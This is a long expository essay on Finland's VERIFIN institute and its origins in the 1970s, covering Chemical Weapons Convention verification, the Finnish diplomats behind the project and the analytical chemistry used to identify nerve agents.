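# VERIFIN: Finland's early investment in chemical weapons verification, and what it suggests for AI

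## What checking a chemical weapons ban involves

The Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (VERIFIN) is a research institute and laboratory in the chemistry department of the University of Helsinki. Its chemists develop methods for identifying chemical warfare agents, and VERIFIN says its main funder is Finland's foreign ministry. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement keep it. For chemical weapons, some of the evidence comes from laboratories, where chemists identify what a sample of soil, water or blood contains.

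Finland's work on verification began in 1973 as a research project of the foreign ministry. States signed the CWC in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. In 1994, between those two dates, the project became VERIFIN, a permanent institute that was separate from the university's departments until the chemistry department took it in at the start of 2010. Kemiamedia (2013), a Finnish chemistry magazine, links the 1994 change of status to the founding of Finland's National Authority, the body that each CWC member names to handle its declarations and inspections. The magazine also refers to a "Verifin" launched in 1973, but the institute did not exist until 1994, so anything Finland contributed during the treaty negotiations came from the earlier project.

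### From the Geneva Protocol to the treaty

Modern chemical warfare began in April 1915. By the end of the First World War it had caused over a million casualties, more than 100,000 of them fatal, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but states remained free to develop, produce and stockpile them. Some 40 states joined the protocol with reservations that let them answer a gas attack with gas, by the count in Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The protocol also did not assign anyone to investigate alleged use.

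Negotiations on a complete ban opened in 1968 in the Geneva disarmament conference, then named the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. Its documents carry the letters ENDC at first, CCD after a name change in 1969, and CD from 1979. The delegations soon separated biological weapons from chemical ones, and a treaty banning biological weapons was ready for signature in 1972. It has no verification measures, and it commits its parties to continue negotiating about chemical weapons.

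Verification was the official reason for the split. The United States and Britain argued that biological weapons had little military value, so a state would gain little by secretly keeping some. Armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly and effectively, so the Western governments wanted international on-site inspections for these, which the Soviet Union and its allies then refused. Bernauer advises some scepticism about this explanation, because armed forces saw value in chemical weapons and were reluctant to give them up. By improving the chemistry, the Finnish project could weaken the objection that nobody could check a ban, but it could not overcome that reluctance.

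The two sides stayed far apart through the 1970s. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular on-site inspection of the destruction of stocks, and in 1984 the United States submitted a full draft treaty, which gave the later text its structure. The Soviet Union changed its position on verification more broadly in 1987. Finland was still an observer at the conference in 1989 and had applied for membership. The negotiators reached final agreement in September 1992, and the treaty opened for signature in Paris in January 1993. It now has 193 members.

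### Why a ban is hard to check

A chemical warfare agent is a toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps in order to kill or injure people. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* uses broader definitions. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or injure them permanently by interfering with the chemistry of the living body. A precursor is any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in producing such a chemical. These definitions cover a good part of the chemical industry, so the treaty exempts chemicals intended for a permitted use, such as farming, medicine, research or protection against gas, as long as their types and quantities fit that use. All other toxic chemicals and precursors count as weapons.

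SIPRI points out that this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, has the large advantage of covering newly invented agents without any amendment. The rule also creates the inspector's main difficulty, since no instrument measures intention.

The chemistry also does not cleanly separate civilian products from military ones. Nerve agents, which disrupt the enzyme reactions that nerves depend on, came out of German research on organophosphate pesticides. Western delegations in Geneva argued that a weapons plant looks much like a peaceful chemical plant, so satellites could not reveal a violation. Bernauer recounts that in the mid-1980s the socialist states tried to address part of the problem by proposing a ban on all commercial production of methylphosphorus compounds, from which certain nerve agents are made. Western states rejected the proposal because they thought it would interfere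 too much with legitimate industry.

The treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds agents and precursors with few permitted uses and carries the strictest controls. Schedule 2 includes important precursors with a wider commercial market. Schedule 3 chemicals have gone into weapons, but industry also uses them in large quantities. The schedules cover more chemicals than they have entries. Mesilaakso (2005), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chemicals Analysis*, a handbook edited at VERIFIN, counts 57 entries, of which 42 are single chemicals and 15 are families that share a structural backbone. The entry for the nerve agent VX, for example, also covers its chemical relatives and their salts. A laboratory may therefore have to recognise a substance that its chemists have never handled.

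Chemical agents break down, which makes the search even harder. What an inspector finds weeks later may be a degradation product, a chemical left behind when an agent decays. It can show that the agent was once present. Mesilaakso notes that Schedule 2 lists degradation products alongside precursors. Agents also continue to break down in sealed samples. The OPCW's Director-General asked the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board about the stability of samples in long-term storage, and Timperley and Forman, reporting the board's advice, tabulate the main degradation products of the scheduled chemicals.

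### What inspectors look at

Inspection starts with a written declaration, which a state must make within 30 days of joining. The state must say whether it has chemical weapons, where they are and how much of each it holds, and must list any production facility it has had since the beginning of 1946. Inspectors then go to the storage sites and compare the declaration with what they find. From that point the state may move the weapons only to a destruction facility.

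Inspectors then check that the weapons are destroyed. The treaty gave its original members ten years to do this, with extensions of up to five more. The process must turn the chemicals, essentially irreversibly, into something unfit for weapons, and the treaty does not allow dumping at sea, burial or open-pit burning. Inspectors watch the process on site and with monitoring instruments, and chemical analysis can confirm what the material is. At the British military port of Marchwood, inspectors used Raman spectroscopy, which measures how a substance scatters laser light, to check the identity of chemicals arriving there during a destruction operation. This example is from an OPCW Laboratory poster with data up to 2014.

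Inspecting civilian industry is a different task, because most of what inspectors see there is lawful. Companies report the listed chemicals they make, process or consume, their government passes the figures on, and inspectors visit a selection of sites. British guidance from DESNZ, the government's energy department, describes the visits as a way to build confidence and deter violations. At plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, inspectors take samples for a narrow purpose, to check that no undeclared scheduled chemical is present, and everyone expects them to find none.

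A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which the suspected state may not refuse. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. That state may protect its secrets, for instance by limiting sample analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their degradation products. According to the laboratory's poster, no member had yet requested a challenge inspection.

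Investigations of alleged use depend most heavily on the laboratory. In these cases, the OPCW's treaty text gives inspectors access to any area that an attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. They may collect soil, vegetation, munition fragments, blood and urine. They also take control samples from neighbouring ground, which help chemists distinguish traces of an attack from what was already in the soil. The chemists have to look for more than the scheduled chemicals, since an attacker may have used one that is not listed.

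### From a sample to a name

In an ordinary inspection, site staff take the sample while inspectors watch. According to the laboratory's poster, inspectors then divide it into eight portions, give one to the inspected state, analyse two on site and keep five in reserve. The treaty favours on-site analysis where possible, partly because less material then leaves the country. If doubts remain, the reserve portions go to at least two designated laboratories, which the OPCW has approved for this work. According to VERIFIN's *OPCW designated laboratory*, VERIFIN is designated for environmental samples and for blood and urine.

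The parcels carry codes, so the chemists who open them do not know where the material came from. They may find many different chemicals in it, but Mesilaakso explains that they must report only what is relevant to the OPCW's question. This protects trade secrets and makes it harder for a laboratory to slant its answer to suit its own government.

The chemists usually begin by drawing the substances of interest out of the soil or water with a solvent. Three techniques then do much of the work of identification:

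- In gas chromatography, a stream of gas carries the vaporised sample through a long, narrow tube. Different compounds travel at different speeds and so come out one after another.
- A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules of each compound into electrically charged fragments and sorts these by mass. The pattern of fragments works much like a fingerprint.
- For nuclear magnetic resonance, chemists put the sample in a strong magnetic field and send radio waves through it. The signals that come back from atoms such as hydrogen and phosphorus show how the atoms around them fit together.

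Laboratories commonly join the first two instruments into one, which the OPCW poster calls the main workhorse of the field. The combined instrument can usually detect a compound at parts per million. To identify the compound, the chemist compares its travel time and fragments with measurements of known compounds. The OPCW's own database held entries for about 5,000 known compounds in 2014. Most of the data came from the combined instrument, with fewer entries from nuclear magnetic resonance. Chemists at the Finnish institute have actively helped build and update the database, according to VERIFIN's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

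### What a result can and cannot show

The same poster claims that chemical analysis gives "unambiguous evidence for the presence of scheduled chemicals". This fairly describes a good identification, but not every result is that certain. The poster also lists what can go wrong. Impurities from an industrial process can confuse the reading, and a false positive, in which a banned chemical appears to be present but isn't, could set off an international dispute. The database may lack the compound a plant is making. Companies may insist on a restricted mode of analysis that shows the chemist only listed chemicals. In a war zone, inspectors may have no safe way to take samples.

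A negative result also has limits. It clears the sample, but whether it clears the site depends on where the inspectors sampled, how soon they arrived and what had decayed by then.

Identifying a chemical correctly does not fully settle whether it is legal, because under the general purpose criterion that depends on its intended use. The same precursor in the same tank can be a lawful raw material or part of a weapons programme. To tell which, inspectors need the declaration, the production records and some sense of whether the quantity suits the stated use. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for an agent in the soil of a bombed village, but identifying the agent does not show who released it or why.

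Chemical analysis can sometimes narrow the list of suspects. Impurities may indicate how someone made an agent, and the treaty requires inspectors to report any that might help to identify its origin. Identifying the culprit takes other evidence too, such as munition fragments and witness accounts. The OPCW also needed a mandate to assign blame for an attack, which its members voted to give it only in June 2018.

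## Choosing the subject and winning the money, 1969–1973

In 1969 the Geneva Protocol already prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, but no treaty banned developing, producing or stockpiling them. There was no inspectorate and no agreed method for testing a suspect sample. Finland's foreign ministry had one official who followed disarmament systematically, and he had other duties. Over the next four years the ministry made verifying a chemical weapons ban a Finnish speciality and found money to begin research. Johanna Suomi (2011) traces these steps in *Ulkopolitiikan ja kemian kädenlyönti* ("The handshake of foreign policy and chemistry"), using memos and letters from the ministry's archive.

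In the summer of 1969 Keijo Korhonen, a ministry official with a doctorate who had come from a university, wrote a memo about the control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He argued that the ministry could hardly deal with these questions without knowledge of the underlying sciences, which very few people in Finland had at an international level, and he proposed a scientific body to advise it. Korhonen then left for a visiting professorship at Harvard, and his successor, Lieutenant Colonel Aimo Pajunen from the general staff, pursued the idea. The foreign minister, Ahti Karjalainen, took an interest, and on 6 May 1970 the government set up an advisory board on disarmament, known by its Finnish abbreviation ARNEK.

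Half of ARNEK's members came from the University of Helsinki and half from the defence forces and their research institutes. They included a microbiologist, a colonel who knew about nuclear weapons and a specialist in chemical weapons. The chairman, Jorma K. Miettinen, was a professor of radiochemistry, and Suomi regards him as by far the most important member. He already chaired MATINE, the scientific advisory board for national defence, and he was known in Pugwash, a series of international conferences where scientists discussed war and disarmament. *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) attributes the movement's usefulness to its access to policymakers and its contacts between scientists in East and West. Miettinen therefore knew the university chemists, the military laboratories and many foreign experts.

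### What a small neutral state could offer

Finland had joined the United Nations in 1955, and by the early 1960s both sides in the Cold War were beginning to recognise its neutrality. President Urho Kekkonen wanted the country to act as a bridge-builder and looked for opportunities in disarmament. In November 1960 he declared that Finland was not neutral on the question of war and peace, and that it would support the most far-reaching workable disarmament proposal, whichever bloc made it. In 1963 he proposed a Nordic zone free of nuclear weapons. Suomi sees self-interest in this policy, since a small state like Finland would be safer in a calmer world.

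Mediation had brought Finland its clearest success. In 1968 it chaired the talks in which the great powers and the non-aligned states agreed on the content of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. A mediator needs capable diplomats and the trust of both sides, but no laboratory. But the role depends on other states wanting a mediator, and the Finns doubted that they would get another such opportunity. Disarmament talks also seemed to require more and more technical knowledge.

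Finland already had scientists working in seismology. A complete ban on nuclear tests would need seismic instruments that could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Nordic countries had formed a working group of seismologists in 1966, apparently the first time Finland brought scientists into its disarmament policy. The field had a clear purpose and experienced partners, but other Nordic countries were also offering services in it, which left Finland less room to stand out. That drawback is an inference, as Suomi cites no document in which Korhonen weighed seismology against chemistry.

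Sweden's example showed the Finns how to work more than what to work on. The Swedes had systematically built expertise in certain areas of disarmament, and foreign experts rated it highly. This gave Sweden what the Finns called a "technical service capability", which carried political weight. A country with such a capability can keep contributing to negotiations even when no one needs a mediator. But it has to pay for the expertise first, and Finland did not yet have it.

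In January 1971, Korhonen concluded that Finland should find one area and concentrate the central part of its disarmament policy there. The area had to suit a neutral state and bear on a current problem. The work had to deal with concrete questions, and above all, Finnish expertise had to convince people abroad.

Events in Geneva narrowed the choice of subject. While at Harvard, Korhonen had learned at first hand that the attempt to ban biological and chemical weapons together was failing. By September 1971 the Geneva disarmament conference, then called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), had spent an important part of its year on a draft convention covering only biological weapons. The Finns were disappointed. Perry Robinson notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the biological treaty's lack of verification, but not every other government did.

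The split left a ban on chemical weapons still to be negotiated, with verification among the main obstacles. ARNEK's members thought that a ban depended first of all on political will, but that governments also lacked a credible way to verify one. Their discussions gave them a reason to work on verification, because technical progress might create trust, which could in turn build political will. This was still a hope that nothing in the negotiations had yet supported.

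Verification research was also under way outside Finland. SIPRI ran a large study of chemical and biological warfare between 1966 and 1973. According to SIPRI's *Technical Aspects of Early Warning and Verification*, the study included an experimental project on how to check that states were not producing organophosphorus agents, the family that includes the nerve agents. The published account of that project summarised a symposium. Korhonen instead had in mind a standing technical capacity that an international body could use.

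### From a private letter to a government decision

Before putting the idea in a memo, Korhonen asked Ilkka Pastinen, the second-ranking diplomat at Finland's mission to the United Nations, in confidence whether verifying a ban on chemical weapons might give Finland the opening it wanted. Pastinen discussed it with his superior, Ambassador Max Jakobson, and both liked the idea.

Pastinen replied frankly on 7 January 1971 that Finland would probably not get another chance to score points as it had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he compared Korhonen's plan to a lemon that Finland could, with luck, keep squeezing for a long time, for its own pleasure and "perhaps even for somebody's benefit". Chemical disarmament was topical, he added, and would stay so for a good while. The slow pace of the talks therefore favoured the plan, because a quick agreement would have left Finland little time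 to benefit from it. Pastinen soon moved to a senior United Nations disarmament post, and in April 1972 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1972) listed him among the Secretary-General's representatives at its meetings.

Korhonen's memo to the ministry's leadership followed on 26 January. In it he identified verification as the obstacle to a chemical weapons treaty and argued that even if states reached agreement, monitoring it would take "specialised technical capacity". A country with this capacity could offer it to an international organisation such as the United Nations, and he thought neutral Finland would suit this role very well. He asked the leadership to let the ministry's political department start planning with ARNEK's help.

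ARNEK replied cautiously within two weeks. In its memo of 8 February, it listed the substances that an investigation of alleged use would mainly have to cover: organophosphates, mustard gases, tear gases, herbicides and other "sabotage agents". It named some chemistry laboratories that could take part, but warned that Finland was short of staff, expertise and, above all, money and suitable instruments.

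The ministry's leaders went ahead despite these warnings. In September Korhonen drafted a secret memo setting out what the government should commit to. Finland would develop methods for identifying chemical agents through international cooperation and share the knowledge with everyone without restriction. At home it would acquire equipment and build technical capacity that might one day serve international tasks. Korhonen stressed that this capacity and a reserve of experts had to be ready well before anyone needed them. On 22 October 1971 the government's foreign affairs committee approved these aims, which committed Finland to work only within its available resources. Nobody had yet allotted any to the project.

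Suomi concludes that officials made the decision for foreign-policy reasons, and the order of events supports her. They were looking for a field that would raise Finland's standing before they settled on chemistry, and they approved the plan even though their own advisers doubted that the country could carry it out. Pastinen's letter is good evidence of this because he was writing privately to a colleague and put Finland's pleasure ahead of anyone's benefit. The plan also fitted with other Finnish initiatives. By autumn 1972, Finland was preparing to host consultations on European security in Helsinki and had decided to open negotiations with both German states.

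However, Suomi's evidence comes largely from the foreign ministry's own papers, where one would expect foreign-policy arguments to dominate. The chemists' letters might give a different picture of what motivated Miettinen. The two motives also overlapped to some extent, because a technical service could earn Finland respect only if foreign experts thought it was good. Even an official who cared only about Finland's standing therefore had a reason to want sound chemistry.

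### The laboratories and what they wanted

The defence forces moved fastest because they had already been studying chemical weapons for a couple of years. MATINE proposed making the military research centre's chemistry laboratory the project's central laboratory. The chemists would have to make model compounds so toxic that the work required a hermetically sealed laboratory, which would first have to be built.

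One laboratory could not support a capacity of international standard, and the planners also wanted academic research. Miettinen suggested the departments of organic chemistry, wood and plastics chemistry, and forensic chemistry at the University of Helsinki, and the department of organic chemistry at the University of Jyväskylä. The professors who led them agreed to work on synthesizing and analysing organophosphates without pay, alongside their ordinary duties.

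They also hoped the project would pay for extra staff and expensive instruments that a department's normal budget could not cover, and let them develop new expertise. Their first plans asked for several gas chromatographs and for computers to run alongside the mass spectrometers and the nuclear magnetic resonance equipment. The plans came to 175,000 marks for 1972 and more than half a million for 1973.

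By this time Miettinen and Korhonen were leading the project. Miettinen chose the lines of research and worked out the technical details. Korhonen, now an assistant head of department, wrote memos to persuade officials and politicians that the work mattered for Finland's image abroad. They visited the main disarmament institutions, together and separately, to promote the plan and collect information.

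### Announcing a project that had no budget

In November 1971, a few weeks after the committee's decision, Finland's representative told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that the country intended to develop a capacity for verifying chemical disarmament and let other countries use it. He compared the plan with the seismological services the other Nordic countries offered.

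Korhonen also wanted to present the plan in Geneva, where the negotiations took place. Finland was not a member of the conference, and an attempt in April 1972 failed. Sweden then helped, and on 27 July 1972 the Swedish minister Alva Myrdal introduced the Finnish government's working paper, numbered CCD/381. The conference attached it to its report. At that point nobody in Helsinki knew whether the project would get any money.

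Suomi reports that the paper aroused great interest because the delegates were then discussing how to define chemical weapons and how to check a ban. She cites the paper itself and a letter that Lennart Eckerberg, a Swedish delegate, sent to the Finnish foreign ministry four days later. Eckerberg had just helped to present the paper, so he may have been inclined to judge it favourably.

The technical parts of CCD/381, most of which Miettinen wrote, drew on the chemistry professors' ideas. According to Suomi, Finland wanted a treaty that would eventually cover all chemical agents. As a first step, the paper proposed that experts classify the most toxic and dangerous ones, the nerve agents. A clear classification would allow chemists to develop their most precise methods for these agents and make it easier for states to conclude a partial agreement about them.

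The paper combined national with international monitoring. For nerve agents this would include watching the production and use of yellow phosphorus, their basic raw material, and of the chemicals made from it. Such monitoring follows materials through industry and does not wait for a suspicious sample to turn up. The national capacity that Finland promised to build had three purposes:

- to check that states obeyed a ban on production,
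- to develop ways of monitoring the safe destruction of chemical weapons,
- to develop methods for showing that someone had used a chemical agent.

The plan had narrowed since ARNEK's memo of February 1971, which covered mustard gas, tear gas and herbicides as well as organophosphates. The paper justified the narrower focus by citing the danger of nerve agents and the prospect of a partial treaty. The focus also happened to suit the professors, who had offered to work on organophosphates.

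Korhonen described the intended chemistry in more detail when he spoke to the First Committee himself on 8 November 1972, again using content supplied by the chemists. The project would rely on enzymatic and chromatographic methods.

Nerve agents block an enzyme, so a chemist can test for them by adding a sample to that enzyme and checking whether the enzyme stops working. Korhonen told the committee that such methods could detect any nerve agent with the greatest accuracy, including compounds that nobody had yet made. This is an advantage over searching for known substances. However, the test does not identify the agent, and insecticides of the same chemical family also block the enzyme, so a positive result requires further analysis.

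For that work the project would use chromatography, especially gas chromatography combined with mass spectrometry and computer processing. These methods could identify the individual agents and their degradation products if the laboratory had a known sample of each compound, called a standard, for comparison. Korhonen said that international cooperation was very important for making these standards.

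He also discussed binary weapons, in which two less dangerous chemicals react to form the agent. He argued that a laboratory could recognise such a weapon by these precursors. One might also have a lawful civilian use, but the other would probably contain a direct bond between phosphorus and an alkyl group, a small chain of carbon and hydrogen atoms. He said this bond was characteristic of nerve agents and very rare in peaceful products such as insecticides. If so, chemists could infer something about a molecule's purpose from its structure, although they can rarely determine purpose from a sample. The project had not yet begun its work, so the speech described what the methods ought to achieve.

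### Persuading the finance ministry

The finance ministry was the worst obstacle, and it took no interest in security policy arguments. The foreign ministry tried to start a scientific study with money from the 1972 supplementary budgets and failed completely. It reduced its request to about 360,000 marks for the ordinary 1973 budget, and in autumn 1972 it received a preliminary, unofficial promise of 150,000.

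Finland later exchanged its marks for euros at 5.94573 to one. At that rate, the ministry's request comes to about 60,500 euros and the promised sum to about 25,000. Because of inflation, the money bought several times as much in 1973 as those amounts would buy today. The promised sum was about two-fifths of the ministry's request and less than a third of what the professors had planned for that year.

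Suomi attributes this partial victory partly to the Geneva conference, which seemed to be concentrating on chemical weapons and so made the subject look timely. Probably more important, Finland had announced the project so prominently that it could not withdraw without losing face. She believes Korhonen had this in mind when he arranged the early announcements, which she calls false starts. The dates fit her view, since the finance ministry refused money early in 1972 and promised some after Myrdal had presented the paper.

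Suomi gives perhaps the most weight to an argument, very probably Miettinen's, that the research would be worth paying for even if nobody ever used the capacity to monitor a treaty. Phosphorus-based pesticides are chemically similar to nerve agents, so chemists can look for residues of either with the same methods. These pesticides were going to become more important as farmers gave up chlorinated ones, which persist in nature. Industry and agriculture would need someone to check for residues, and Finland was falling behind other countries because it had no research institute for environmental chemistry.

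The argument removed the largest risk for the finance ministry. Nobody could say in 1972 whether or when a chemical weapons treaty would come, but the instruments and trained chemists would be useful either way. The argument did not support everything the foreign ministry wanted to do, because it justified work on organophosphates but not on mustard gas or on more diplomatic tasks, such as writing papers for Geneva.

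The argument's effect is hard to establish. The foreign ministry repeated it in its budget requests for years, which suggests that officials there thought it worked. But Suomi cites no internal finance ministry papers, and the threat of embarrassment abroad would also explain the promise. The officials who granted the 150,000 marks may have wanted a respectable domestic reason for doing so, since Korhonen had made it difficult to refuse.

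The project began officially on 1 March 1973. Five laboratories had agreed how to divide the work and had plans ready for about two years, and a part-time coordinator, Louna Pirilä, joined them. ARNEK and MATINE competed at first over which should help the foreign ministry direct the research, although Miettinen had chaired both. ARNEK had the main role until 1975, when the project's leaders gained the right to deal directly with the ministry on questions that required knowledge of chemistry.

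In July 1974 Finland sent the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1974) a paper with results from its project on analysing and identifying chemical agents. The founders had planned for two or three years of work, but by the end of 1975 nobody was talking about stopping. The project brought a diplomatic benefit in 1979, when, according to Suomi, Finland became the first outside country with the right to attend all the Geneva meetings on a chemical weapons ban, including the informal ones.

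## Building a method to identify unknown samples

As Korhonen had told the United Nations in November 1972, the project could identify individual nerve agents only if it had known samples of them for comparison. The project's first large task was to make and measure these reference compounds.

### Five laboratories and a part-time coordinator

The five laboratories that began work in March 1973 were probably the four university departments and the defence forces' chemistry laboratory, since Suomi finds these five in the 1972 planning papers. Pekka Hirsjärvi, J. Johan Lindberg and Antti Alha led the three Helsinki departments, and Jaakko Paasivirta led the one in Jyväskylä. Under the plans, the universities would research analysis, how to make intermediate compounds, and the reactions by which agents break down. In a 2013 speech, Foreign Minister Erkki Tuomioja paid tribute to Professors Miettinen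 and Marjatta Rautio as leaders of the project and its successor institute.

The professors were unpaid and the coordinator worked part-time, so the arrangement cost the ministry little while giving it access to chemists and instruments it did not have. It also meant the data came from several laboratories. A spectrum recorded in Jyväskylä would have been of limited use in Helsinki unless both laboratories worked the same way, so the project needed common procedures within Finland before it could propose any to other countries.

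The work quietly continued beyond the two or three years originally planned. Suomi explains that in the mid-1970s the superpowers seemed likely to agree on at least a partial ban on making and storing chemical weapons, which looked like almost the only way to continue détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs. Her evidence includes memos that the foreign ministry attached to its budget proposals for 1976 and 1977, in which officials had good reason to make the prospects sound promising. The chemists also had no obvious point at which to stop, because each agent they measured had precursors and degradation products still to measure.

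Finland sent a report to Geneva every year from 1973 to 1980. Suomi cites the papers CCD/412 (1973), CCD/432 (1974), CCD/453 (1975) and CCD/501 (1976). Finland followed them with a booklet in 1977, CCD/577 in 1978, CD/39 in 1979 and CD/103 in 1980. Suomi credits the reports with winning the respect of foreign experts. Some contact also took place in Finland, where Pugwash held a three-day workshop on chemical warfare in April 1974, from which SIPRI published a report.

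### Measuring nearly 150 compounds

The Finnish chemists could hardly buy nerve agents from a supplier, so they had to synthesise model nerve agents and closely related compounds before they could study the properties that help to identify them. A reference compound must be pure, or the chemist must at least know what impurities it contains. Otherwise the laboratory records an impurity's signals as the agent's and repeats the mistake with every later sample.

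The project also examined which available instruments could identify chemical agents. The chemists used the most suitable techniques under fixed, repeatable conditions to collect preliminary data on nearly 150 agents and degradation products. Suomi does not say when they reached this total, but the papers she cites for the resulting system are from 1978 and 1980.

For gas chromatography, fixed conditions mean the same coating inside the column, gas flow and rise in temperature during the run. In mass spectrometry, the chemist must keep the energy of the electrons that strike the molecules constant, because higher-energy electrons produce a different mixture of fragments. Without such rules, two laboratories could get different results for the same compound.

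Nearly 150 compounds is a small collection compared with the number of possible agents. In a chapter of the handbook that Mesilaakso edited, Stefan Mogl of the OPCW later estimated that three nerve agent entries in Schedule 1 of the treaty cover more than 270,000 possible chemicals, and that a single entry in Schedule 2 covers millions. The Finnish collection would amount to less than 0.1 per cent of those nerve agents.

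That percentage understates how useful the collection was, because states have only ever stockpiled a few of the Schedule 1 chemicals, according to Mogl. A modest set of reference data could therefore cover the agents an inspector was most likely to find. It gave much less protection against a state that invented a new agent to escape detection.

Data on degradation products make a small collection more useful. Many nerve agents share a core of phosphorus and carbon and differ in the groups attached to it. As water breaks them down, many end up as the same simple acid. A laboratory with reference data for that acid can find traces of agents its chemists have never measured, although they may not be able to tell which agent was present. Sometimes the agent itself survives. In one case mentioned in the handbook, chemists detected the nerve agent sarin, still intact, on a painted metal fragment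 four years after the fragment was contaminated.

### The retention index

The time a compound takes to travel through a gas chromatograph varies between laboratories. A longer column or a slower gas flow delays every compound, and columns change as they age. Chemists therefore compare each time with those of standard compounds run under the same conditions. The usual standards are straight-chain hydrocarbons, which are chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. They take longer to come out with each extra carbon atom.

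The retention index gives each standard a value of 100 times its number of carbon atoms, and places every other compound on the scale between them. If the temperature of the column rises steadily, the formula is:

I = 100 × [n + (t − a) / (b − a)]

Here *t* is the time at which the unknown compound comes out, *a* is the time for the last standard before it, *n* is the number of carbon atoms in that standard, and *b* is the time for the next standard, which has one more carbon atom.

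Suppose the 10-carbon standard comes out after 10.00 minutes, the unknown after 10.35 and the 11-carbon standard after 11.00. The unknown's time is 0.35 of the way between those of the two standards, so its index is 100 × (10 + 0.35), or 1035. A second laboratory with a slower column might record 14.00, 14.49 and 15.40 minutes. The times differ, but 0.49 divided by 1.40 is also 0.35, so the index is still 1035.

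Real columns agree less closely because their coatings hold back some types of compound more strongly than hydrocarbons, so the index can shift if a laboratory changes to another coating. At a constant temperature, chemists subtract the time the gas itself takes to cross the column, then calculate the index from the logarithms of the remaining times. If the gas's time had already been subtracted from the times in the first example, this calculation would give an index of about 1036.

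A difference of one unit can matter because some compounds have very similar indices. An OPCW note on its reference data (2001) lists two forms of a nerve agent in the sarin family, with indices of 915 and 918. Their atoms are joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. On the timescale of the first example, that three-unit gap is less than two seconds.

The same note lists a form of the nerve agent soman at 1044, nine units above the invented unknown. A chemist would keep soman as a candidate if the allowed difference were ten units, but reject it if the limit were five. The more consistently a laboratory repeats its own measurements, the smaller the difference it can safely allow, which is why the Finnish project put so much effort into fixed conditions.

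### From a soil sample to a report

The 2005 handbook describes a mature form of the identification procedure, which used better instruments than in the 1970s but still relied on reference data.

The work begins with sample preparation. A solvent does not extract every compound of interest, because some, including many degradation products, tend to stay in the water. Mogl describes how inspectors recover these by gently evaporating the water. Many of them would also stick in the column or fail to vaporise, so the chemist first attaches another chemical group to them, a step called derivatisation. The laboratory then needs reference data for the altered compound, because its travel time through the column and its fragments differ from those of the original.

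The next step is screening, a first search for anything that needs a closer look. A chemist can fit the gas chromatograph with a detector that responds mainly to phosphorus, so that most of the ordinary contents of soil don't show up. The laboratory wants to avoid missing an agent and can tolerate some false alarms. Olli Kostiainen of VERIFIN wrote the handbook's chapter on screening by gas chromatography, the longest in the book.

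For each suspicious compound, the chemist then compares the retention index and mass spectrum with the reference data. It helps to run a blank, a clean sample of similar soil prepared the same way. If the blank gives the same signal, the compound probably came from the laboratory.

If both measurements agree with the reference data, the chemist checks the result with an independent technique, such as nuclear magnetic resonance. The chemist then names the compound in the report and includes the measurements, so that another chemist can check the identification. If the laboratory found nothing, the report should give the smallest amount the method could have detected. The chemist can check that the method would have found the agent by adding a known quantity of it to part of the sample and treating that part in the same way.

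Analysis is easier when the laboratory knows what to expect. At a plant that destroys chemical weapons, the state has already declared the agent, and inspectors only need to confirm it. Mogl considers it significantly more demanding to show that a sample contains no undeclared scheduled chemicals, because the method then has to cover as many scheduled chemicals as possible.

He also notes that inspectors at a destruction plant may compare travel times with a standard that the inspected state supplies, which makes them partly dependent on that state. With reference data from elsewhere, they can check the compound's identity for themselves, so published data has a political use as well as a chemical one.

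### Why one match is not enough

Many unrelated compounds can have nearly the same retention index. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a soil extract contains 500 harmless compounds, and that one in 50 has an index close enough to a particular agent's to count as a match. The chemist would find about ten false matches. If only one in 200 of those also had a similar mass spectrum, there would be, on average, one false match in every 20 extracts.

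The calculation works only if a compound that happens to match on one measurement is no more likely to match on the other. This is often roughly true of a retention index and a mass spectrum, and each can make up for a weakness of the other. For example, close relatives of a nerve agent may break into the same main fragments because they share the part of the molecule that contains phosphorus, but they often have different retention indices because the rest of the molecule is larger or smaller.

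Nuclear magnetic resonance adds a different kind of evidence because it leaves the molecule whole. It generally needs more material than mass spectrometry, so chemists may not be able to use it on trace amounts. The OPCW later required its laboratories to use at least two techniques.

Using more analytical techniques does not protect against contamination. A laboratory that makes nerve agents for reference could contaminate a soil sample with a trace of one. Every instrument would then identify the agent correctly, but the report would wrongly conclude that it was in the original soil. Only blanks, clean working and careful records can reveal this error.

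Diplomats in Geneva made a similar point about verification as a whole. In a working paper of August 1977, annexed to the report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1977), Mexico warned that no system could give complete certainty and that a single method was rarely sufficient. It recommended combining methods that reinforced one another.

### The cost of a wrong answer

If a laboratory reports a false positive, an innocent state is accused of breaking a treaty, and the dispute could damage both the treaty and the laboratory. Finland had particular reason to fear this error, because a false report against either bloc would have harmed its reputation for neutrality.

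If the laboratory misses an agent that was in the sample, the violator keeps its weapons and the states that gave theirs up are less safe than they think. This error is also harder to discover than a false positive, because a falsely accused state will demand a second analysis, but usually nobody has a reason to open the reserve sample after a negative result.

False positives become a larger problem when violations are rare. Suppose two of 1,000 samples contain an agent, and a test detects both but also gives a false alarm for one clean sample in 100. It would produce about ten false alarms and two correct detections, so most of its positive results would be wrong. If a confirmation step wrongly accepted only one false alarm in 100, about one batch of this size in ten would lead to a false accusation.

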